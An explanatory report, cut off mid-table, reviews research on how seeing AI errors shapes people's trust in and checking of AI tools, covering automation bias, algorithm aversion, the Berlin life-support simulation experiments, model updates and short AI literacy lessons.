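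Whether projection is a mistake depends on the model. The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4 got about 98% of the easiest questions right and did slightly worse on harder ones. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 points for every point of human difficulty, almost exactly the decline people had expected from ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues compared successive language models and also found that success tended to fall as tasks got harder for people, although the models sometimes failed even the easiest tasks. Human difficulty is therefore often a useful guide to AI performance, but a much less reliable one than it is to human performance. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, since a user who knows little about a system may have nothing better to go on.

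People extend these conclusions to some tasks but not others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 tasks. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people in these examples generalised from maths to physics but not to literature. A pupil who sees the garbled map may therefore doubt the tool's answers about history more than its poetry. Vafa and colleagues also found that when the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People had seen the better models succeed, so they trusted them with questions the models got wrong.

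### From belief to behaviour

A 5-point change in a stated belief might not change what anyone does. Dreyfuss and Raux tested behaviour in a field experiment, which comes closer to an error demonstration than their maths study does. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. It matches each question to a store of answers vetted by the site's staff, so it typically fails by giving a sound answer to the wrong question. When one user asked which car seat was best, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. When another user asked the same thing in slightly different words, it discussed brands of baby food.

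Parents who rated these answers found both useless, but the baby food answer stranger. The median parent thought there was a 13% chance that a reasonable person would make the installation mistake and a 0.5% chance that one would make the baby food mistake. The researchers assembled five such pairs and recruited 905 people who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive. Each person saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable of each pair for 451 people and the less reasonable for the other 454.

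After the first useless answer, people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell about 14 points more if they saw the stranger mistakes than if they saw the more reasonable ones. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the people who saw the more reasonable mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 1.3% of those who saw the stranger ones, but that is only about 15 people and 6 people.

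In all five pairs, the more reasonable answer was also rated slightly more useful on average. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for them, but they may still explain a little of the effect. The experiment also stopped at the second failure, so it cannot show whether more good answers would have won people back.

The result is awkward for teachers because the errors that reduce trust most are the least likely to mislead anyone. A parent who asked about car seats and got advice about baby food would ignore it. A plausible but wrong answer about car seats would be far more dangerous, but would probably reduce trust in the chatbot less.

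Even unavoidable errors can put people off an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for outcomes that no forecaster could predict without error, such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, in experiments where they couldn't see the algorithm err. The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms and are disappointed by the first errors they see.

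In Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), participants searched for targets with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. When the aid had failed on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials too. They also became more willing to report a target, and this shift in response bias made their overall performance worse than that of people whose aid had erred only on difficult trials. The aid did one narrow visual task, so the experiment cannot show how far distrust would spread across a chatbot's many uses.

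### What happens as the AI improves

Projection encourages an all-or-nothing view of AI. If ability is a single quantity, a tool that beats people at one kind of task should beat them at every kind, so there is no reason to use it for only some tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of maths questions. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions.

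Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a question to a person or to the AI and then seeing whether the answer was right. They then chose who would answer ten questions of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. For the other 58, it was a nameless "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

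These groups were small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. The researchers think many of those people misjudged which set was harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained after adjustment for that. Many people in the Morgan group still chose badly after 60 rounds of immediate feedback, far more than most chatbot users ever get.

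Never using the AI was a worse mistake than using it for everything. The best policy gives an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, using the AI for everything gives 13.2, and never using it gives 10.1. That mistake is also harder to correct. In the formal version of the theory, never using the AI is a stable outcome however good the AI is, because someone who never uses it sees nothing that would contradict a low opinion of it. An error demonstration that put a learner off completely could lead to this outcome.

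An appendix to the paper extends the theory to an AI that improves over time. A firm has one kind of task that is easy for people and one that is hard. The AI starts out failing at both, never gets worse and ends up perfect at both. The firm knows how good its human workers are, sees every success and failure, and judges the AI entirely by human difficulty (λ = 1). Its belief about the AI's ability is always the one that best fits the current results. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that the firm adopts the AI later than it should, and then typically gives it too much work at first.

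The human success rates from the experiment can illustrate the stages. Assume that the AI is equally good at both kinds of task, and that success follows the logistic curve common in exam scoring. The firm will then compare the AI's average success rate with the human average, which is 50.5%:

| AI's success rate | Best use of the AI | Use under full projection |
|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | None | None |
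| 23% to 50.5% | Hard tasks only | None |
| 50.5% to 78% | Hard tasks only | All tasks |
| Above 78% | All tasks | All tasks |

An AI with a 40% success rate would do much better than people on the hard tasks. But a firm that tried it on every task would see it do worse than people overall, conclude that it was less able, and drop it. If the success rate were 66%, the firm would conclude that the AI was better at everything. A firm that never tried the AI might never adopt it.

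The firm in this model has no memory. It delays because it misjudges the current AI, and would do so even if nobody had ever shown it an error from an older one. Remembering such an error could plausibly lengthen the delay, but the proof does not establish that. The model assumes that λ never changes, so the firm never learns that AI has its own pattern of strengths. The model also leaves out errors that nobody notices. If the firm missed some of the AI's failures, it would overestimate the AI and start to over-use it sooner.

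Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled what happens when workers misjudge an improving AI. In their model, the more capable the AI seems, the less effort workers with limited time put into each project and the more projects they take on. If they underrate the AI, total output still rises as it improves, but more slowly. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI reduces total output. So a demonstration that made people too cautious would delay the benefits of better models, while one that made them trust any output without garbled text could cause total output to fall as models improve. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in real workplaces is unknown.

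### An experiment that found no clear difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected errors on easy tasks to discourage AI use more than errors on hard tasks would, but their main result did not support this.

The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from a chain of three boxes to a branching diagram of seven boxes. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each one it drew correctly. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This rule makes it best for people to bid what the chance is worth to them.

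More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The kind of error made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap did not grow with more errors.

This evidence deserves at least as much weight as the maths experiments because Anthis and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, used real money, and tested generative AI on a realistic job. But they designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and going from one error to five changed bids by only 6 cents, so they could have missed a modest effect of easy errors.

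Some of their other results do point towards such an effect. Participants answered survey questions before and after the task about how useful they expected AI to be. Their expectations fell further after easy errors than after hard ones, though the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Pupils who are new to AI might react the same way, but the researchers found this pattern while exploring the data, so it needs a fresh test.

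The bids also show that people respond little to an error rate even when they can see it. Someone who expected to match the tool's record in the demonstration, and didn't mind risk, would have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Some participants may have doubted their ability to write the prompts, which would explain why bids were low at every error rate but not why they varied so little.

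### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that participants in the diagram study saw the tool succeed at complex diagrams as well as fail at simple ones, since they all watched it attempt the same ten.

A success on a hard task can completely cancel the extra damage of failing at an easy one. In the invented example of strong and weak tools, an easy failure alone leaves an 11% chance that the tool is strong. An easy failure with a hard success leaves a 38% chance, the same as an easy success with a hard failure. This is because, under the logistic curve, the estimate of ability for a given set of tasks always depends on how many the tool gets right, not on which ones. People who projected fully could therefore have bid the same after either kind of error. Anthis and colleagues' result does not contradict projection, but it does show that easy failures need not be especially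 damaging.

In the maths experiment, by contrast, people saw only one result before they revised their estimates, so an easy failure had no hard success to offset it. Error demonstrations usually work the same way. The teachers in Charleston, for example, saw the map but did not then see the same tool do something difficult.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an un-humanlike tool if they can tell when it will fail. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators are far better than humans at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. The diagram tool's failures followed a clear pattern, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot. A class shown one garbled map doesn't see enough failures to learn a pattern. The researchers propose to test this explanation by making the errors random or tying them to something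 obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels.

The easy failures also differed in how strange they were, which may be why the parents reacted more strongly than the bidders. A tool that cannot connect three boxes is disappointing, but an answer about baby food is bizarre when the question was about car seats.

The target-detection experiments need a different explanation, because those participants did see the aid's record over many trials. They could probably tell when the aid had missed an obvious target, but could overlook a miss on a difficult trial. If so, the easy errors reduced trust more partly because people noticed more of them.

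A failure on an easy task therefore seems to do extra harm to trust mainly when it is bizarre and people don't also see the tool succeed, as in the map demonstration.

### When somebody went looking for the failure

Somebody also chooses the example in a demonstration, so it isn't a random sample of the tool's work. The parents in the Dewey experiment saw two useless answers out of five, although other parents had found the chatbot useful in the large majority of cases. A teacher who wants an absurd error can be even more selective by trying prompts until one fails.

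Suppose that a system gets 1% of answers wrong and a teacher tries 200 independent prompts. The chance that every answer is right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The teacher therefore has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure to show. The table gives the chance for other error rates and numbers of attempts:

| Error rate | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
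| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

A failure that took a long search to find is very weak evidence about the error rate. Imagine a class that thinks an AI's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. If the teacher tries one prompt in front of them and it fails, they should be 95% sure that the rate is 20%, because such a failure is 20 times as likely at the higher rate. If the teacher has tried 200 prompts at home and brings in a failure, they should be only 54% sure, because 200 prompts would almost certainly produce a failure at the higher rate and probably would at the lower rate too.

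The class can make this adjustment only if it knows about the search, and even then many people would not. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), people estimated a quantity from a selected set of signals, and a substantial share of them averaged the signals they could see and ignored the missing ones. A teacher could help by mentioning the number of attempts, since "one failure in 200" gives the class a rough error rate.

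An AI tool's failures cluster on particular tasks, so the results of real prompts are not independent. A teacher who knows that an image generator garbles small labels may need only one attempt to produce a faulty labelled map. That failure is fair evidence about how the generator handles labelled maps, but not about how it handles other tasks.

The public as a whole searches for errors on a much larger scale. If people ask a chatbot 100 million questions a day and one answer in a million is absurd, they will see about 100 absurd answers a day and share the funniest. If the next model gives absurd answers a tenth as often, they will still see about ten a day. Someone who judges AI by the screenshots they see could easily miss the improvement.

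## Does experiencing a failure keep people checking when later failures are rare?

A class that laughs at a garbled map in September may use chatbots until June without noticing another error. Seeing the map will protect students in June only if its effect lasts through a long run of answers that were right or looked right. Psychologists have long studied how pilots and control-room operators behave with automatic systems that rarely fail, and a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether an early failure keeps people alert for a later one.

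### Why reliable automation discourages checking

Mosier and Skitka (1996) called people's tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing information themselves "automation bias." It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation, as the New York lawyers did when they filed ChatGPT's invented cases. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not report it, as a coach would if they relied on an AI summary that left out three key teaching moments.

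Complacency can cause both, and it tends to reinforce itself. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a feedback loop in which each correct recommendation raises a person's trust, and the person then puts less effort into checking. Because the system is usually right, checking less usually does no harm, which encourages the person to keep doing it. The more reliable the system, the longer this can go on. A failure sets off a second loop in the opposite direction by lowering trust and prompting more checks.

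Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that an automated aid's failures lowered people's trust more than its successes raised it. They had 75 adults pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rate their trust after each of 40 trials. Trust fell further after a failure when the person's final answer was also wrong. It also fell slightly further when the aid failed on a picture that the person had already got right alone, although this difference was only marginally significant. This pattern fits the idea of human projection, since people seem to mind more when a machine fails at something they can do themselves.

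But enough successes can still restore the trust lost after a failure. In the Berlin experiment, this took about 20 correct diagnoses for one wrong diagnosis. If that ratio held generally, people's trust would stay level in a system that was wrong once in 21 times, or about 5% of the time. A system that is wrong once in 100 times has 99 successes for each failure, so people's trust would recover long before the next failure.

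### One early failure

Manzey and colleagues put 88 engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve, an alarm came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. Once the student confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. Students could first check the diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work.

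For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the aid gave a wrong one. At that point, they expected the session to continue and had no reason to be on guard. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 20.4% followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail at the start.

The early failure also changed how much people checked. Among the students who had the longer run, those with an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap did not narrow significantly over two hours. Stated trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure and then largely recovered, though it never reached the other group's level. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have concluded that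 most of the effect had worn off.

This is the best evidence that an early failure can have the lasting effect teachers hope for. But it becomes much less clear when the results are split by the length of the run:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The early failure seems to give complete protection after five correct diagnoses and hardly any after 20, but the numbers are too small to show that the protection wears off. Only two of the 44 students with an early failure made the error. If the length of the run made no difference, both would still be in the same group nearly half the time by chance. The protection also appears to fade partly because students without an early failure made fewer errors after the longer run, which is the opposite of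 what the feedback loop predicts.

There were also too few people, and too few correct answers in a row, to show that the protection lasts. Two errors among 22 people are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 29%. A run of 20 correct answers is short for a good chatbot. A chatbot with a 5% error rate averages about that many correct answers between errors, and one with a 1% error rate averages 99.

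The researchers warned all the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses, according to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), the conference report on the same experiment. The experiment therefore compares a warning alone with a warning plus a failure. Of the students who received only the warning, one in five followed bad advice. Pupils whose course tells them to "always verify" are in much the same position as those students. Because every student was warned, the experiment cannot show whether the warning did any good by itself.

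### A failure of a different kind

In that experiment, the first and last failures were both wrong diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used the same simulation in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* to test what happens when the later failure is of a different kind.

They analysed results from 23 engineering students, and again warned all of them that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid correctly diagnosed all ten faults for one group. For the other group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the researchers gave feedback to make sure the students noticed. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

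| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing missed alarms during practice made the students much better at noticing the next one. They also checked the readings more often when nothing seemed wrong, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 in the other group. The groups were very small (18.2% is two people out of 11), but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

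However, this experience did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Both groups had been checking about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students followed the wrong one. They still relied on the aid's diagnoses even though they had learned not to rely on its alarm.

Experiencing wrong diagnoses in training had a similarly narrow effect. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that it made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly. But in an exploratory analysis of data from its early work on wrong diagnoses, the Berlin group found that the experience did not make people monitor the system more closely while the alarm was silent.

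A demonstration that shows only one kind of error may not teach people to check for others. A pupil who sees "Sopth" written across Egypt may learn to distrust the labels on AI-drawn maps and still accept an invented citation. Even a pupil who has learned to check citations may not notice that a summary has left something out, because nothing on the screen prompts a check. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every main function, which is practical for an aid with two functions but less so for a chatbot with hundreds of uses.

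But distrust sometimes spreads. Bahner and colleagues mention an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which it spread between separate functions of one system, and in Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's search task, failures on easy trials lowered trust on difficult ones. The Berlin students had spent hours learning how the system worked and could easily tell an alarm from a diagnosis. Pupils may be more inclined to see a chatbot as a single thing. If so, the map would make them warier of the chatbot's citations, but also of tasks it does reliably.

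By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned did nearly as well as the others. They had learned about as much from one failure during the real task as the other group had from two in practice. So the main benefit of the practice was preventing a first mistake. This benefit could be larger for chatbot users, because many never find out about their first mistake and so don't learn from it.

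### Looking without seeing

People sometimes miss an error even after checking the evidence. In the 88-student experiment, 11 people followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened every reading, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

The researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the five who had opened everything, four could not correctly recall the readings. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, but it was much lower. The fifth student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

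Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They first suspected it after an earlier experiment with 56 students, in which 18 followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after opening all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error slowed down sharply when a reading did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on the contradictory readings than on the others.

A pupil could do the same with a chatbot's sources by opening the link, seeing a page on the right subject and closing it. Counting opened links would make this look like good checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem among programmers, citing a study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. The participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible sign of trouble. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have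 exposed the particular fault.

These results are consistent with the best-known review of the field, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

The Berlin experiments are consistent with this sentence if "prevented" means eliminated. Two students followed the final wrong diagnosis even after an early failure, missed alarms during practice did not reduce commission errors, and many people who were warned still made errors. But the experiments contradict the sentence if it means that training makes no difference, because one early failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. Manzey, who worked on the review and both experiments, does not treat training as useless, since the 2012 paper suggests that operator training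 should take account of how much a failure teaches.

### What happens when errors are rare

Rare errors are also harder to catch because people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things seldom appear, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures of objects for a target, such as a tool. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) later found the same effect in newly trained airport security screeners.

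Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) identified two causes of missed targets. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one, and they stop searching sooner. Needing more evidence is a change in response bias, which is sensible up to a point but becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a weapon in a suitcase.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect in people who label cases for use in AI systems, and found that combining several people's judgments does not always help. Doing so usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But in one of the studies, when targets made up only 10% of the cases, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more judgments made the misses worse. Similarly, if most pupils in a class would miss an error in a chatbot's answer, a class vote will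 do worse than a single pupil at catching it.

No known study has measured the low-prevalence effect in people who check a language model's answers. There is some reason to expect it, since Bahner and colleagues cite several experiments in which highly and consistently reliable automation made people complacent. But checking an answer is not much like scanning a suitcase, because someone who looks up a court case in a legal database gets a clear result, however rarely the database has exposed an error. The effect seems more likely when people skim an answer for anything that looks wrong, which is probably what most people do most of the time.

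Even if the effect carries over in full, people still miss fewer errors when the model is better. Suppose that people check 1,000 answers and miss errors at the same rates as in the picture searches. If 10% of the answers are wrong, they miss 16% of the 100 errors, or 16. If 1% are wrong, they miss 30% of the ten errors, or three, even though each error is nearly twice as likely to be missed.

The recent experiments with language models do not settle the matter either, because their error rates are mostly high enough that each participant sees several errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people who made decisions using a language model's answer, with no uncertainty estimate, did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When the answer came with an estimate of its overall uncertainty, they reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers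 and 40% of the right ones. When the estimates applied to particular relationships within the answer, people clicked on links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. Estimates for individual tokens made no significant difference.

People in that experiment who saw a plain answer had no cue for which answers to check. An error demonstration does not provide one either, unless it shows a feature that future errors will share.

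The missing experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could show half the participants a chatbot error, then give everyone 100 answers of which only the last is wrong, and count how many people in each group catch it. To detect a difference as large as the one in the Berlin experiment, they would need about 75 people in each group. At two minutes per answer, the experiment would take about 500 hours of participants' time. The researchers could also vary whether the first error was absurd or plausible, which none of the Berlin experiments did.

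### Better AI and less effort

People may also check an AI system less because they have heard it is good, before they have used it. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people can therefore do worse work with a better AI system.

The argument starts from a simple model in which a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a careful review guarantees a correct decision but takes effort that the recruiter values at 0.10. If there is a 12% chance that the AI's advice is wrong, following it blindly is worth 0.88 on average and reviewing is worth 0.90, so the recruiter reviews and is always right. If the AI improves and the chance of an error falls to 8%, following it is worth 0.92, so the recruiter skips the review and is right only 92% of the time. The decisions have become worse, although the recruiter made the sensible choice both times. An employer who suffers from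 the bad decisions but doesn't feel the effort might prefer the worse AI.

Dell'Acqua also proves that, in this model, people who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions. A recruiter who still believed in the 12% error rate would keep reviewing and would always be right. This is a serious argument for outdated error demonstrations, because an exaggerated idea of how often AI fails could protect people who would otherwise stop checking.

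To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's maths ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the applicants' real maths scores were available. Recruiters had either no AI or a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Those with AI knew how accurate their system was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which nobody got feedback.

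Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and were less likely to follow the system's advice than those with the 85% system. They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined whether they were right with how confident they were. They made slightly more correct decisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results were much the same in the first and second halves of the main task, so recruiters seem to have decided early on how much effort to make, rather than gradually paying less attention.

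Collins (2024), in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, identifies a serious problem with the usual interpretation of this experiment. By Collins's reading of the results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the stronger one. Recruiters with the stronger system would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed its advice. They did worse because they overruled good advice too often.

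Collins also doubts that the difference between the two systems would appear again if the experiment were repeated. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the two descriptions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters read that one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have affected how hard people worked. Collins is more confident about the effects on time and effort.

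The case for exaggerating the error rate therefore depends on whether a careful person does better than the AI. In Dell'Acqua's model, a careful person is always right. In the experiment, however, unaided recruiters were less accurate than either AI system, and more suspicion would probably have made their decisions worse. The assumption is nearly true for checking citations, because a few minutes' search will show whether a source exists. Exaggerating the problem of invented citations therefore mostly makes people spend more time checking, but a demonstration that leads people to replace good advice with their own guesses also makes them less accurate.

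### When an update moves the errors

In all these experiments, the system's ability stays the same. Real AI systems change, and even an update that improves a system can invalidate what users have learned about it from experience.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), participants worked with an AI system over many rounds and learned when to overrule it. The researchers then replaced the system with a more accurate one. If the new system made errors in cases where the old one had been right, people kept trusting it in those cases, and the person and the AI together could do worse than before the update.

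The researchers measured this with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. As a hypothetical example, suppose an old model answers 100 questions and gets only the 20 arithmetic ones wrong. A user who has learned this checks only the arithmetic and catches every error. The new model gets 90 answers right, including all the arithmetic, but invents citations in the other ten. The user checks the 20 arithmetic answers unnecessarily and accepts all ten invented citations. The new model is right on 70 of the 80 answers the old one got right, so the compatibility score is 87.5%. The error rate has halved, but the user now accepts ten errors instead of none.

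Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They proposed a training method that penalises a new model for errors the old one did not make, which can reduce overall accuracy somewhat. A general chatbot has so many uses that a developer would have trouble even measuring compatibility for all of them.

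Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking a new system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

An error demonstration can teach pupils a visible sign of errors that later becomes outdated, as happened to what Bansal's participants had learned about where the AI made errors. The harm to pupils is probably smaller in one respect, because a single demonstration gives them a less firm idea of where the errors are than dozens of rounds with feedback would. But the participants kept getting feedback after the update, which gave them a chance to notice the change, while a pupil who accepts an invented citation may not find out until a teacher looks it up.

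### From trained operators to the public

The Berlin experiments come closest to testing whether an early failure has a lasting effect, but their participants were very unlike ordinary chatbot users. Before the 88-student experiment, participants trained for about four hours, and according to Reichenbach and colleagues, only those who then passed a skills test could take part. They knew which readings would confirm or contradict each diagnosis. Most people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a tenancy agreement do not know what would show that the answer is wrong, so a failure can make them more worried without making them better at checking.

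Checking was also unusually easy for the students. It took a few clicks, and those who had an early failure didn't spend significantly longer on it than the others. Verifying a chatbot's answer may take several minutes and a visit to another website, so people have more reason to stop checking. Manzey and colleagues warn that their sessions compressed a process that takes months or years at work into a few hours, and that they can't tell how this affected the results.

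The early failure in Berlin was also quite different from a classroom demonstration, because it happened to the students while they were doing the task, and the wrong diagnosis looked just like a right one. If a student accepted it, the repair failed and the warning light stayed red. The teachers in Charleston watched somebody else's request go obviously wrong, and none of them had been about to rely on the map. People probably learn more from direct experience than from watching, but the Berlin group did not compare the two. A teacher could get closer to the experiment by having pupils use a plausible wrong answer in their work before revealing the error.

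## Have AI literacy lessons changed how people rely on AI?

Few pupils will get training like that of the Berlin students. A typical AI literacy lesson explains how chatbots work, shows a few of their mistakes and advises pupils to check the answers. Researchers have tested only a handful of such lessons by observing how people then use AI output, and the results conflict.

### A four-minute lesson

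*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short written lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school. Nineteen students, chosen at random, read the whole lesson, and the other 17 read only its opening, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The full lesson also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave tips on writing prompts and showed screenshots of mistakes. In one, ChatGPT had put numbers in the wrong order, and in another it had described an Estonian statesman as a wrestler.

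Students spent about four minutes reading the text, which covered more than a demonstration of an obvious AI error like a garbled map would. It warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and that it may explain quantum physics well and then fail a simple logic problem. It also told students to check facts elsewhere.

The students then did eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Puppart and Aru had picked four right answers and four wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first. For each puzzle, students either used GPT-4o's answer or rejected it and chose from four others.

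| | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right answer (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the difference in under-reliance was statistically significant. So the lesson apparently made students reject more good answers without clearly making them accept fewer bad ones.

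Neither estimate is precise. The reported figures are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise, and with a rise in under-reliance of 2 to 33 points. A trial would need about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point fall in over-reliance. This trial neither showed a reduction nor ruled one out, so the paper's title is too strong. Puppart and Aru also dropped five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which probably left the lesson group with more careful readers than the other group.

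A general aversion to ChatGPT still seems the simplest explanation for the rise in under-reliance. Puppart and Aru, who found the rise hard to explain, doubted this because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. Over-reliance was lower in the lesson group, but the trial was too small to show whether that difference was real.

The decision times support the same conclusion. Students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru saw as a benefit of slow thinking, but students who took longer over its right answers also accepted fewer of those. The lesson didn't slow students down either, as they took about 1.6 minutes per decision with or without it.

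Rejecting a wrong answer also helped the students little. They went on to find the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases, or 32%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. On one puzzle, about a faulty set of scales, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams. More than half of the students accepted the answer anyway, so even an absurd error can go unnoticed in the middle of a calculation.

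### The same students with a better chatbot

Few people outside an experiment would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The trial's figures can illustrate the effect of the same behaviour at other error rates, but this is only arithmetic on a very small trial, not a forecast.

Students who had the lesson rejected 51.3% of wrong answers (the hit rate, in signal detection theory) and 36.8% of right ones (the false-alarm rate). Students who didn't have the lesson rejected 44.1% of wrong answers and 19.1% of right ones. Both groups leaned towards accepting answers, but the lesson group leaned less, with a criterion of about 0.15 compared with 0.51. The lesson group was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.37 compared with 0.73, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

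If the chatbot's error rate is p, the share of answers that students rightly accept or reject is

p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The table keeps H and F fixed and changes only p:

| Error rate | Right decisions with the lesson | Right decisions without it | Right decisions if a student accepts everything | Extra good answers rejected for each extra error caught |
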